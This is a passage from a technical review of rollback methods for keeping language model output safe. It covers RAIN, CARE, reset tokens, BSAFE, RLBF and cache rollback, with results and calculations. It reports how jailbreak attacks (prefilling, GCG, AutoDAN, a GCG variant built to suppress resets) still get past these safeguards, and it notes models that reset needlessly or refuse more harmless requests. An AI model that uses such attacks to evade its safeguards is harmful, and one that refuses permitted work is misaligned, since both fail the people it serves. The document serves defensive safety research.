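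Storing old prefixes is not enough if the search always extends the highest-scoring ones. The prefixes it has just extended stay in the pool, and they and their continuations keep outranking older ones. An overrated wrong step can therefore keep the search from ever returning to an earlier prefix. Tran and colleagues instead draw a random part of the pool and extend the best prefixes in it. They draw a smaller part when the pool's average score is lower, which gives low-ranked prefixes a better chance of being extended. In the shop example, a draw might include the greeting but not the promise, so the model would continue from the greeting even if the checker had overrated the promise.

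With Qwen2.5-7B, drawing a random part of the pool raised average accuracy on four sets of problems from 51.6% to 54.7% and used 12% fewer tokens. A second method selects prefixes by weighted random sampling, and giving it access to old prefixes raised accuracy from 51.1% to 53.8% with almost the same number of tokens. These gains are modest, and one of the four sets has only 30 problems. They fit the theory of Azarmehr and colleagues, in which a search may need to return to an older state when its scores are unreliable, but never when they are exact.

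### When the checker covers only part of the goal

A compiler can check exactly whether a program compiles, but not whether it does what the programmer wants. In the best HumanEval result from Jiang and colleagues, rollback raised the share of programs that compiled from 75.1% to 97.6%, and the share that passed the tests from 26.7% to 57.3%, compared with ordinary generation at the same settings. Rollback removed almost all the errors the compiler could detect, but many others remained. Similarly, a safety system could remove every disclosure its classifier recognizes and still let through a description of the customer's house.

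Wu and colleagues also tested their system on security repairs, which are closer to a safety rule. It improved the seven models' scores by 3 to 6 points over restarting, compared with 13 to 20 points on HumanEval. The security gains are hard to interpret because the score measures how closely a repair matches a reference solution, not whether the program is secure.

In the test-writing task, the trained verifier scored almost as well as the exact one, so losing an exact checker need not matter much. But the trained verifier had learned from examples in which a parser had located the first error, and it judged only one narrow kind of text. No parser can provide such labels for a rule against disclosing an address in any wording.

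Backtracking a short distance many times is also riskier with an imperfect checker, because each retry is another chance to miss a violation. A compiler can reject the same syntax error 72 times. If a safety checker misses 5% of violations, independently each time, it has a 98% chance of letting through at least one of 72 violating attempts, and a 49% chance for 13 attempts.

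## Rollback experiments with safety classifiers

Safety classifiers make mistakes that compilers and parsers don't. In experiments on safety constraints, these mistakes affect both when the system backtracks and how researchers count its successes.

### A model that judges its own text

In an early system, the language model was its own checker. Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, had models search for harmless responses without any further training. RAIN builds a response in short pieces of a few tokens, and it searches before it settles on each piece:

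1. The model proposes several possible next pieces.
2. The system follows the most promising path through the pieces it has stored and asks the model whether the resulting text is harmful. It asks twice with the answer options swapped, in case the model favors one label, and averages the scores, which are −1 for harmful and +1 for harmless.
3. It updates the average score of every piece on that path, adds new pieces at the end and rewinds to the last settled token.
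4. After enough rounds, it settles on the piece it has visited most often.

At each step along the path, the most promising piece is the one with the highest value of

$$v + 2p\,\frac{\sqrt{n_{\text{all}}}}{1+n}$$

where $v$ is its average score, $p$ is the model's probability for it, $n$ is the number of visits to it and $n_{\text{all}}$ is the number of visits to all the alternatives at that point. The second term draws the search toward likely pieces that it has rarely tried.

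RAIN never rewinds past a piece it has settled on, so it has to detect problems before it settles. In the shop's response, a bad score for the address would count against the promise only if the search reached the address before settling on the promise.

When a text scores badly, RAIN also marks down alternatives with a similar meaning, though by less. This is a rough way to avoid paraphrases of the failed text, which a ban on exact wording would miss. Removing this step raised the success rate of an automated attack on a Llama 2 chat model only slightly, from 19% to 22%.

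Li and colleagues compared RAIN with having the model write 500 complete responses and pick the best. GPT-4 judged how many of the final responses were harmless:

| Model | One response | Best of 500 | RAIN | Accuracy of the model's own judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% | 52% |
| LLaMA 30B | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% | 81% |

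The two smaller models judged harm only slightly better than chance, which probably explains why choosing among 500 responses barely helped them. RAIN still gained about five points with the same judgments, perhaps because it averages many of them for each piece of text. On the larger models, RAIN took about four times as long as ordinary generation.

On another model, LLaMA-2 13B, ten human raters judged 96.6% of responses harmless with RAIN, compared with 89.5% without it. The benefit against automated attacks grew with model size. RAIN cut their success rate from 94% to 19% on Vicuna 33B, but only from 86% to 72% on Vicuna 7B. The researchers did not test attacks designed to defeat RAIN.

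### A hidden buffer of recent tokens

Later systems use a separate checker and let the reader see the response while the model is still writing it. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, describe a loop of this kind:

1. The software holds the newest $b$ tokens in a hidden buffer and displays older ones.
2. Each time the model has written another $b/2$ tokens, the checker reads the user's request and the whole response so far, including the buffer.
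3. If the checker flags the text, the software erases the entire buffer, and the model writes $b$ new tokens under some intervention meant to make them safer.
4. The software repeats this until the text passes or the retries run out.

If the retries run out, the model continues generating, so a harmful response can still reach the reader. Hu and colleagues suggest that a system could refuse instead.

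The rollback depth always equals the length of the buffer, wherever the problem began. If the checker flags the shop's response at token 35, a buffer of 20 tokens takes the model back to token 15, in the middle of the promise, which the model will probably finish. A buffer of 30 takes it back to token 5, before the promise. If a violation starts before the buffer does, the reader has already seen part of it. The checker reads that part too, so it may flag every possible rewrite. This resembles a solver's dead end, but CARE cannot go back any further.

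Hu and colleagues measure the delay in wait tokens. A response with $r$ retries has

$$w = b(1+r)$$

wait tokens, because the reader waits once for the buffer to fill and again for each rewrite.

The CARE experiments ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on BeaverTails, a set of questions for testing safety, with a 40-token buffer and at most five retries. In a pilot study without intervention, 12.28% of the model's responses were harmful.

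One intervention, contrastive decoding, makes tokens less likely if they are favored by an uncensored version of the model that is instructed to ignore moral and legal limits. Applying this at full strength to every token reduced harmful responses to 6.55%, but the win rate against GPT-4o's responses, with GPT-4o as the judge, fell close to zero. Applying it only after a rollback reduced harmful responses to 4.57% and kept the win rate at about 50%. So even a crude rollback rule can be useful if it limits a damaging intervention to the passages that need it.

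### What the model writes after going back

In their own intervention, Hu and colleagues give the model the request and the flagged response and ask for a brief self-criticism that begins "oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The software puts this criticism at the start of the emptied buffer, truncating it if it doesn't fit, and the model continues from there. By then the erased text is no longer in the model's context, so the criticism is its only record of the failure.

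They compared this with simpler ways of refilling the buffer:

| After the rollback | Harmful responses | Win rate against GPT-4o | Average wait tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain resampling | 10.06% | 58.3% | 66.2 |
| Fixed apology, then resampling | 6.09% | 55.2% | 54.2 |
| Self-criticism with no set opening | 5.79% | 54.7% | 58.3 |
| Self-criticism that opens with the apology | 4.53% | 56.0% | 57.1 |

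The buffer held 40 tokens in every case, so rollback depth can't explain these differences. Resampling after the rollback did little on its own, while adding self-criticism cut the harmful share by more than half. The fixed apology alone achieved about 70% of that reduction. By contrast, handwritten sentences had little effect on average in Macar and colleagues' blackmail experiments. An apology may work better because it resembles the opening of a refusal, which strongly influences what a safety-trained model writes next. The exact wording seems to matter little, since an opening with "wait" gave a harmful share of 4.44%.

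Applying the formula to the wait tokens gives an average of 0.65 retries per response for plain resampling and 0.43 for self-criticism. Self-criticism, the better intervention, therefore also saved time, even though it adds its own text.

Readers see the apology but not most of the text it refers to. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to find out where a girl he likes lives. The checker interrupts the response three times. After each apology, the model starts another list of suggestions, and every list includes social media and mutual friends. The last list is more cautious, but the model keeps repeating the same ideas because the criticism describes them only as intrusive and doesn't specify which ones to drop.

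### More retries or a longer return

Hu and colleagues also tested a version of CARE that uses less compute by going back only once. After the first flag, it keeps the intervention on for the rest of the response and makes no more checks. With plain resampling, 10.72% of responses were harmful under this version, compared with 10.06% under the full version.

If the pilot study used the same questions, a single retry repaired about 13% of the harmful responses, and up to five retries with continued checking repaired 18%. Five independent retries with a 13% chance each would have repaired about half. The later retries were therefore much less useful than the first. This pattern resembles thrashing in a solver, and it would be expected if repeated flags are a sign of a bad prefix.

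With contrastive decoding at full strength, the single-rollback version left 3.54% of responses harmful, compared with 4.57% for the full version, but its win rate was about four points lower. Its reported average wait of 39.9 tokens seems to leave out the rewriting, because the formula gives 80 tokens for any response with a rollback.

One experiment compared two ways of using extra waiting time, both with self-criticism. The first kept the buffer size fixed and raised the retry limit in steps from 1 to 28. The share of harmful responses levelled off at about 4.5%. The second allowed one retry and lengthened the buffer from 20 tokens to 60. Its share of harmful responses was about 1% at 120 wait tokens and still falling. Response quality gradually declined in both.

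This result favors going back further over trying again from the same place, but the two series differ in more than rollback depth:

- A longer buffer keeps more text from the reader, so the software can still erase a violation when the flag comes late.
- It has room for a longer self-criticism. In a 20-token buffer, the apology takes up much of the space, and the software cuts off most of the criticism.
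- It also reduces the number of checks, because the checker runs once per half buffer. Each check then covers more new text.
- If the flag comes within the first 60 tokens, a 60-token buffer takes the model back to the very start, where a safety-trained model is most likely to refuse. Some of the gain may come from these full restarts.

A cleaner test would hold back 60 tokens in every run and vary only how many of them the software erases. It would make this comparison for both plain resampling and self-criticism.

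The paper also gives two starting buffer sizes for the series with more retries, 40 tokens in one passage and 20 in the caption of the results. If it was 40, retries beyond the five in the main experiment helped very little. If it was 20, many short rollbacks eventually worked as well as a few longer ones. The reported waiting times are also hard to explain. With one retry and a 60-token buffer, the average wait could reach 120 tokens only if the system rolled back every response, but about seven in eight were harmless to begin with. The figure may be the longest possible wait instead of the average.

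The same average can also mean very different delays for readers. A 60-token buffer delays every response, and one retry brings the wait to 120 tokens. With a 20-token buffer, most responses start sooner, but a response that uses all 28 retries keeps the reader waiting for 580 tokens.

### Choosing the return point from the text

Other systems replace the fixed number of tokens with a unit of meaning or reasoning. *C-SafeGen* (2026) describes a system that splits a response into claims and checks each one. It backtracks unless the checker's scores for the permitted categories exceed those for the forbidden ones by a set margin. A larger margin makes generation safer but slower. Backtracking by claim avoids returning to the middle of a sentence, which the 20-token buffer would do in the shop's response. But the promise and the address are separate claims, and the promise would pass the check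 on its own.

*SafeSpec* (2026) works with steps. When the safety score of a step is too low, the system returns to the state before it, adds a prompt that tells the model to reconsider the request, and has a small model write $K$ alternative steps. A larger model scores them and keeps the safest. If each alternative is safe with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is safe is

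$$1-(1-p)^K$$

Five alternatives give an 18% chance of at least one success when $p$ is 4%, and an 83% chance when $p$ is 30%. The rollback and the prompt are meant to raise $p$, and the CARE results suggest that raising $p$ is more useful than increasing $K$.

Both methods react to the latest claim or step, but the risk may have built up over many of them, as in the reply that drifted toward the customer's front door. Adding up the losses gives a return point where the total first exceeds a threshold, though the threshold still has to be chosen. At a loss of 0.008 per token and a threshold of 0.1, that point would be about the thirteenth token of the drift, before the reply had become much riskier.

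*RBCBF*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, builds on this idea. It attributes violations to risk that accumulates along the prefix. Its system chooses rollback steps from the prefixes where that build-up was decisive, then changes the next-token probabilities to satisfy several rules at once. In tests with adversarial prompts, the system produced fewer harmful responses than earlier rollback methods and substantially reduced repeated violations.

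This is closer to backjumping than a fixed buffer is, because the return point depends on the history of the response, although it is chosen using an estimate of risk rather than a proof. The system also corrects what the model writes next, so either the better return point or the correction could reduce repeats. In the CARE experiments, the correction alone had a large effect.

### When the checker also keeps the score

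In CARE, the same classifier triggers the rollbacks and decides whether the finished responses are harmful. The 4.53% of responses that are still rated harmful at the end are therefore mostly ones the classifier had already flagged when the retries ran out. If the software had returned a refusal in those cases, the measured rate would have fallen to nearly zero, even with a poor classifier.

Violations that the classifier misses don't appear in the results. Suppose 15 of 100 responses are harmful and the classifier flags 12 of them. If rollback reduces the number of flagged responses to 4.5, the true number of harmful responses is still at least 7.5, because the classifier missed 3 from the start. It could be higher, since some rewritten responses may pass while still being harmful in a way the classifier misses. The apology could add to the problem if it makes a response sound responsible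 without removing the harmful content.

A second classifier can catch some of these cases. For the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team ran CARE with its own token-by-token checker and had two other models score the results. The model writing the responses was Qwen3-4B, with a 40-token buffer and up to five retries:

| How the model responded | Scoring model | Safe without CARE | Safe with CARE |
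|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 85.7% |
| Directly | WildGuard-7B | 64.7% | 95.7% |
| After reasoning | Qwen3-235B | 43.8% | 72.0% |
| After reasoning | WildGuard-7B | 59.0% | 88.9% |

Both scoring models found a large improvement, so the benefit of CARE doesn't depend on using one classifier for both jobs. They disagreed much more about how many unsafe responses remained. For direct responses, one found 14.3% unsafe and the other 4.3%. That gap is wider than most of the differences between interventions in the original experiments, so a rate such as 1% or 4.5% means little without the name of the model that measured it. A second model also isn't always fully independent. An earlier version of Qwen3-235B helped label the checker's training data, although Qwen3-235B was the stricter of the two here.

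Late flags may help explain why CARE did worse when the model reasoned first. In a separate test on 813 responses without reasoning, 86% of the checker's first flags fell within the sentence that human annotators had marked as the start of the violation. With reasoning included, the checker detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in only about 67% of 569 cases. A 40-token buffer would often be too short for the rest. Consistent with this explanation, the average wait was longer with reasoning, at 101 tokens (about 1.5 retries per response) compared with 70 tokens (about 0.8 retries) for direct responses.

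False alarms depend even more on the choice of checker. *PGuard* (2026) compares how often checkers flag harmless text. On responses from two benchmarks of harmless requests that sound dangerous, a larger version of the Qwen Team's streaming checker flagged 0.5% on average, and a checker called NExT-Guard flagged 44%. On responses from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, the rates were 1.9% and 8.1%. CARE would therefore interrupt about one in fifty WildChat responses to apologize for something harmless if it used the Qwen checker, and about one in twelve if it used NExT-Guard.

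## Experiments with models trained to retract their own text

CARE uses a second program to decide when to erase text. Developers can instead train the model to decide, by adding special tokens to its vocabulary that tell the software what to remove. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) introduced a backspace token that deletes one token. Zhang and colleagues' reset token discards the whole response. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models to mark a passage and rewrite it. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (RLBF; Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2025) trained models to output the number of tokens to erase.

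Suppose that each model reacted to the shop's response at token 35, as soon as the address was complete:

| Design | What the model writes next | What the reader keeps | What the model continues from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backspace | Four backspace tokens | Tokens 1–31 | Tokens 1–31 |
| Reset | A reset token | Nothing | All 35 tokens and the reset token |
| BSAFE | The address again, between two markers, and a replacement | Tokens 1–31 and the replacement | Apparently everything, with the address twice |
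| RLBF | A token for the type of violation and a token for "erase 4" | Tokens 1–31 | All 35 tokens and both signals |

### Deleting one token at a time

Cundy and Ermon wanted to stop small errors from growing, not to enforce safety rules. To teach the model to use the backspace token, they inserted wrong tokens into some of the training text and followed each with a backspace and the correct next token. They also changed the training objective to penalize the model when its own generated text drifted away from the kind of text in the training data.

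Researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 5,000 arithmetic questions. Inserting wrong digits, which resemble real mistakes, improved accuracy more than inserting random tokens. In another test, they gave the model four answers that began with wrong digits. The model deleted the false start each time, and two of its final answers match the correct solutions, although the paper's caption counts three. On web text, a score for resemblance to human writing rose from 0.85 with ordinary training to 0.91 with a new training objective. Ordinary training with backspace examples scored 0.84, so examples of deletion did not raise the score without the new objective.

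The model can erase a longer error with several backspaces, but after each one it has to choose whether to delete more, without access to the text it has just deleted. In the shop's response, three backspaces would leave the house number at the end of the text. If the model didn't treat that number as a problem by itself, it would stop deleting and probably write the street name again.

### Training a model to start over

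Zhang and colleagues started from prompts $x$ with a safe response $y^+$ and an unsafe response $y^-$. They cut each unsafe response at random positions until a classifier, Llama Guard 2, flagged the part before the cut. In the first stage of training, they minimized the average of

$$-\log p\bigl(R \oplus y^+ \mid x \oplus \mathrm{prefix}(y^-)\bigr) - \log p\bigl(y^+ \mid x\bigr)$$

where $R$ is the reset token and $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. The first term teaches the model to reset after an unsafe opening and then respond safely. The second teaches it to respond safely from the beginning. The unsafe opening appears only as input, so this training doesn't make the model more likely to write it.

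The second stage used direct preference optimization, which makes a model favor one response in a pair over the other. There were two kinds of pair:

- An unsafe opening, a reset and a safe response beat the complete unsafe response.
- A plain safe response beat a safe opening followed by a reset and an unsafe response.

The training set had 1,367 safety pairs and 12,260 general ones. An equal mix of the two made the models less helpful without making them much safer.

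The researchers then tested the models on 1,033 prompts, with the software always choosing the most probable token:

| Model and training | Violations without the reset token | Violations with it | Responses with a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, first stage | 10.6% | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, both stages | 10.8% | 6.1% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, first stage | 5.3% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, both stages | 5.2% | 1.5% | 49.9% |

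In the abstract that Zhang and colleagues published at ICLR 2025, Llama's violation rate falls from 6.1% to 1.5%, but the table gives a different baseline for Llama and lists 6.1% as the rate for Gemma with the reset token. With the table's baseline, Llama became about 3.5 times as safe, not four times. Llama Guard 2 helped select the training data and also judged these results, so the rates may leave out violations that it misses, as in the CARE experiments.

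The table shows that the first stage had little effect because the models rarely reset. After the second stage, they reset far more often than the baseline models violated a rule. If Llama's first attempts were about as safe as the baseline's, roughly nine in ten of its resets were false alarms. In one example, the model declines to write fake news, resets, and declines again.

The preference pairs may explain the needless resets, since they penalize such a reset only when an unsafe response follows it. Zhang and colleagues mention a kind of pair that would discourage needless resets before safe responses too, but they did not try it.

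### The cost of resets and their limits

On the safety prompts, the first token that was not retracted arrived about a second later on average, and useful tokens per second fell by about 12%. Lowering the reset token's score by 5 before choosing each token removed most of this slowdown with little loss of safety. Lowering it by 20 doubled the rate of violations. On ordinary requests, resets were so rare that throughput hardly changed.

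The wait would probably be longer than the one-second figure in a service that must never show text it may retract. The model can reset at any point, so the software would have to hold back the entire response until the model finished it.

When the software sampled tokens instead of always choosing the most probable one, 14.4% of baseline Llama's responses violated a rule, compared with 2.8% for the model with the reset token. Even when the baseline wrote two responses and only the safer one was kept, it had more violations than the model with the reset token had with a single response.

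Zhang and colleagues also measured how often four kinds of attack produced a harmful response from Llama:

| Attack | Success without resets | Success with resets | Responses with a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, which supplies the start of the response | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| GCG, an automated attack | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| GCG adapted to suppress resets | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% |
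| AutoDAN, another automated attack | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |

The model failed to reset in 15.5% of AutoDAN attacks, but 37% of the attacks succeeded, so in at least 21.5% the model reset and still gave a harmful response. Resetting to the start of the response leaves the prompt unchanged, so it cannot remove a cause that lies in the prompt.

In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model to use the reset method. In a comparison in the paper's August 2026 version, the method resisted some attacks better than ordinary reinforcement learning. But it did substantially worse when the test supplied unsafe reasoning for the model to continue, and it refused more harmless requests. Its poor performance on supplied reasoning conflicts with the original experiments, where it did well against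 prefilling. The comparison isn't an independent replication, because two researchers worked on both papers and the second paper used the reset method as a baseline for a new method.

### Rewriting a marked passage

Sel, Li and colleagues object that restarting wastes work when a model has written pages of good code and one offensive comment. A BSAFE model instead writes a marker, repeats the offending passage word for word, writes a second marker and a replacement, and then continues. The repetition identifies the text to remove. Each safety policy can have its own markers, so an operator can make the model more or less likely to retract text under a particular policy.

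Gemma 2 27B wrote the training data, which consisted of 128,000 questions and answers with harmful sentences and corrections. One correction changes "He is smart and confident" to "They are smart and confident" in a description of a good leader. A local rewrite suits this kind of error because the rest of the answer doesn't depend on it. It works less well in the shop example, where the model would write the customer's address again to delete it, and the promise to list everything would stay.

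In the main test, models had to continue 100 responses that began helpfully and then turned harmful. Attacks succeeded in 52% of cases against the ordinary instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, 45% against a reset method and 9% against BSAFE. The comparison between the last two is weak because the test examples had the same form as BSAFE's training data, and because the paper attributes the reset method to Qi and colleagues, whose training makes a model switch to a refusal without erasing anything.

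Sel, Keshava and colleagues later found that the training data had lowered the quality of ordinary answers. A judge preferred the BSAFE model's answers to those of the standard instruction-tuned model only 28.2% of the time. The original paper had tested mathematical performance, which hardly changed.

### Erasing a stated number of tokens

RLBF avoids the repetition by having the model output the type of violation and then the number of tokens to erase. The software holds recent text in a small buffer, removes that many tokens from it, and adds whatever the model writes next.

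The first stage of training uses data that Sel, Keshava and colleagues call BSAFE+. They split a safe response from the model into $r_1$ and $r_2$ and insert a violation $v$ between them. After $r_1 \oplus v$, the model should name the violation, erase $|v|$ tokens and continue with $r_2$. The paper's formula leaves $v$ out of the model's input, presumably by mistake, because a model trained that way would learn to erase safe text. With 300,000 such examples, the loss of quality almost disappeared, and the judge preferred the trained model's answers 49.4% of the time.

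In the second stage, the model writes its own responses and another language model, the critic, judges them. The rewards are:

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe response without retracting anything | +1 |
| Left a violation in place | −1 |
| Retracted a violation and continued safely and usefully | +1 |
| Retracted a violation but continued badly | −0.2 |
| Retracted text that contained no violation | −0.5 |

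Unlike the preference pairs for the reset token, these rewards penalize a needless retraction even when the text after it is safe. Let $r$ be the chance that a passage contains a violation, and suppose that every correction succeeds. The average reward is then $1.5r - 0.5$ for retracting the passage and $1 - 2r$ for leaving it, so retracting is better only when $r$ is above about 43%. That threshold is high for a rule like the shop's. Lowering it to 5% would require raising the penalty for leaving a violation in place from 1 to 27.5.

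The rewards also give the model little reason to avoid violations in the first place. A corrected violation earns as much as a clean response, and if 95% of corrections succeed, violating and correcting earns 0.94 on average. An ablation, which switches off parts of the method, fits this. These are the shares of harmful requests from LMSYS, a collection of chatbot conversations, that produced a harmful response:

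| Version | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 24% |
| Reinforcement learning without retraction | 22% |
| BSAFE+ training only | 14% |
| Full RLBF | 1% |
| RLBF, no retraction in the middle of a response | 7% |
| RLBF, no retraction at all | 18% |

Without its retraction signals, the RLBF model was only slightly safer than the model that had never learned to retract. Most of its safety gain therefore came from erasing violations, although a model trained to depend on these signals may do unusually badly without them. Retractions outside the middle account for 11 of the 17 points between the last row and the full method. The paper doesn't define the middle, but many of these retractions presumably came early, where erasing a few tokens is almost the same as restarting.

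The critic doesn't have to be very accurate. The one in the main experiments judged about 98% of 100 handmade examples correctly. When the researchers trained with a weaker critic that was right 82% of the time, attack success on LMSYS rose from 1–2% to 2–4%, depending on the model. The critic is used only during training, where its mistakes can partly cancel out over many examples, whereas a checker like the one in CARE has to judge every retry.

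### Inserted violations hide the earlier cause

Suppose the shop used the BSAFE+ method to build training data. It would take a careful reply about an order, insert the customer's address, and train the model to erase the address and continue with the original text. The original reply contains no promise to list everything, and the right rollback depth is always the length of the inserted passage plus any neighboring text that belongs to the violation. The training data would therefore contain no case in which an earlier sentence led to the disclosure. In the shop's real failure, the model would probably erase the four address tokens and leave the promise.

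The attack results suggest a related weakness in BSAFE+ training, which seems to help less with violations the model writes itself. Sel, Keshava and colleagues tested an attack that places harmful text in the middle of a response, much as their training data does. BSAFE+ training reduced the attack's success rate from 68–81% for the instruction-tuned models to 3–6%. On the harmful LMSYS requests, where the model writes the violation, the rate fell much less, from 24–28% to 14–17%. Reinforcement learning on the model's own responses reduced the LMSYS rate to 1–2% and left the rate for the inserted-text attack about the same.

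In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that, for reasoning models, failures written by other models cover too few of the mistakes that a model makes itself. During training, they run a checker over the model's reasoning, cut it at the first flagged token and later have the model continue from there. The model earns a reward if the final response is safe and doesn't refuse a harmless request. On one set of attacks, Qwen3-8B responded safely 95.1% of the time after this training, compared with 80.2% with the method of Peng and colleagues, which uses reasoning from other models, and 82.8% with ordinary reinforcement learning.

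The Self-ReSET method starts from the first visible sign of trouble and does not erase any text. It did less well when harmful intent entered the reasoning gradually. In these cases, two models using it responded safely only 23.5% and 37% of the time, though no other method tested exceeded 10.5%.

Returning to the cause matters less if training can teach the model to break its promise. *SafeRI* (2026), which covers models that process images and text, trains a model to stop just before the first risky token with a sentence such as "I should stop here" and then continue safely. With this training, the shop's assistant would still promise to list everything, but it would decline to give the address. In the earlier example, 30% of continuations from token 31 were safe, and such training could raise that share without moving the rollback point. A constraint solver can't do the same, because it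 can't change what follows from a bad choice.

### Output rollback and state rollback

Reset models and RLBF perform only an output rollback, which removes text from what the reader sees. A state rollback also restores the model's internal state to what it was before the erased text. Most of that state is in the key-value cache, which stores calculations for earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to repeat them. Cundy and Ermon's software shortens this cache with every backspace. RLBF leaves the cache unchanged, so the model continues from everything it wrote, including the erased text.

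With output rollback alone, the rollback depth determines how much text the reader loses, but the retracted text stays in the model's context and still influences the next token. An RLBF model could erase 26 tokens instead of four to hide the promise, but the promise would still be in its context. The rewards in the table don't penalize a longer retraction if the result is useful, but the model gains little from learning to make one. A reset also doesn't give the model the clean start assumed in the retry calculations, where 95% of fresh responses complied.

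Text left in the context can strongly affect what a model writes next. When Peng and colleagues had four reasoning models continue from the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning, the average share of safe responses fell from 58% to 37%. Those models had no signal to disregard the text, but a reset token provides one to a model trained to use it. Zhang and colleagues report that such a model's responses after a reset are almost always safe outside the attack tests. The signal may therefore outweigh the failed text in ordinary use, but the AutoDAN results show that it doesn't always do so.

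Discarded text that stays in the cache can also change later decisions. In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that this happened in 25 of 63 test cases, and in none after the software rebuilt the cache. In the shop example, an address that the reader never saw could still appear in the answer to a later question. The software can prevent this by rebuilding the conversation from the displayed text before the next turn.

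State rollback takes little compute if the software performs it immediately, because it only has to drop the end of the cache. It takes more once the model has written later text that must be kept. *KVEraser* (2026) explains that the cached state of every token after a deleted passage is still affected by that passage, and that removing the effect exactly means reprocessing those tokens.

After a full state rollback, the model faces the same distribution as before, so something else has to change. *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* (2026) describes a method that restores the cache to its state before the last token, then adjusts the model's activations to steer the next attempt. Output rollback leaves the failed text in the context, which may help the model avoid repeating it or may draw the model back to it. Running the same trained model with and without cutting back the cache would show which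 effect is stronger, but neither the reset experiments nor the RLBF experiments included that comparison.

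## Recording failed generations so that they do not recur

After a full rollback, only luck or some record of the failure can make the next attempt turn out differently. A constraint solver records a learned clause, which is certain and often covers many failures at once. For generated text there are four main kinds of record, and each is weaker than a learned clause in some way:

| Record | What it prevents | Safe text it excludes | Main cost | How long it stays useful |
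|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact failed text | The same tokens after the same prompt | None, if the flag was correct | Memory | One prompt |
| A pattern | Any text that matches it | Harmless matches | Repeated backtracking | Until the pattern is out of date |
| A note in the context | Nothing with certainty | Hard to predict | A longer, more distracting context | As long as the software includes it |
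| Changed model weights | Nothing with certainty | Hard to predict | Training | Until the next round of training |

### Exact failed texts

Suppose that a model writes two-letter sequences and a rule forbids *aa*. The software can remove *aa* in two ways, with different results:

| Sequence | Model alone | Correct reweighting | Masking the last letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| *ab* | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
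| *ba* | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| *bb* | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Correct reweighting divides the probability of each permitted text by the total for all permitted texts, 0.60, so *ab* stays one and a half times as likely as *ba*. Masking instead sets a token's probability to zero if no permitted text can follow it. The model still writes *a* first 70% of the time, and the mask then forces a *b*, so *ab* gains all the probability that *aa* had.

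Token-by-token rejection causes the same distortion, which can be large in practice. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked a model for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1. Without constraints, its output ended in 1 about 90% of the time. They then added a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1. When they masked the tokens the grammar ruled out, only 30% of outputs ended in 1, because after a first 0 the model had to write 00000.

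Correct reweighting depends on the value of each prefix, which for *a* is 3/7, since four sevenths of its continuations are forbidden. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, learns these values from earlier samples. It starts by giving every prefix that the grammar allows a value of 1, then repeats three steps:

1. Draw a sequence with masking, multiplying each token's probability by the estimated value of the prefix it would create.
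2. At every position in that sequence, give each masked token a value of zero.
3. Working back from the end, replace each prefix's estimate with the average of the estimates after its possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities.

The first sample follows the masked column of the table. If it is *ab*, ASAp learns the value of *a*, and all later samples follow the correct distribution. If it starts with *b*, ASAp learns nothing about *a*. The second sample is therefore *ab* 56% of the time, which is closer to the correct 50%.

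The estimates never fall below the true values, and they converge to them as the number of samples grows, though sometimes slowly. On some tasks, 2,000 samples barely brought ASAp closer to the right distribution, and *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) likewise notes that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. On one string-processing task, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs and masking produced 12, but on another ASAp produced 69 and masking produced 363.

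Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, remove the early bias. Their algorithm, CARS, which is unrelated to CARE, keeps a similar record but doesn't mask tokens merely because the grammar forbids them. It lets the model make a mistake, rejects the whole sequence and records the prefix that made it invalid. Let $p_u$ be the chance that a continuation of prefix $u$ avoids every recorded prefix. CARS then draws the next token $a$ with probability

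$$P(a \mid u)\,\frac{p_{ua}}{p_u}$$

If the first draw is *aa*, CARS rejects it and lowers $p$ from 1 to 3/7 for the prefix *a* and from 1 to 0.60 for the empty prefix. The probability that the next draw starts with *a* is then $0.70 \cdot (3/7) / 0.60 = 0.50$. Every accepted sequence, including the first, follows the correct distribution.

CARS also records invalid continuations that the model didn't generate. At each position in a sample, a grammar checker lists every token that would be invalid next, and CARS adds these to the record even if the sample was valid. In the paper's example, the model has to write sums such as 1+0+1 and instead writes 0++. Recording only that prefix removes about 9% of the model's probability from later draws, while also recording the other invalid continuations found by the checker removes more than 60%.

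Parys and colleagues prove that, as the record grows, the acceptance rate never falls and the expected gain per sample never rises, so the software can stop recording once the gains become small. CARS needed 440 attempts to produce 100 valid XML files, while plain rejection sampling and a method that recorded only the failures had not done so after 2,000. On database queries, 57.8% of CARS's results were correct, compared with 52.5% for masking, and it needed 1.11 attempts per query. The record took up 431 megabytes in the median run but 285 gigabytes in one planning task.

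### When the record chooses the return point

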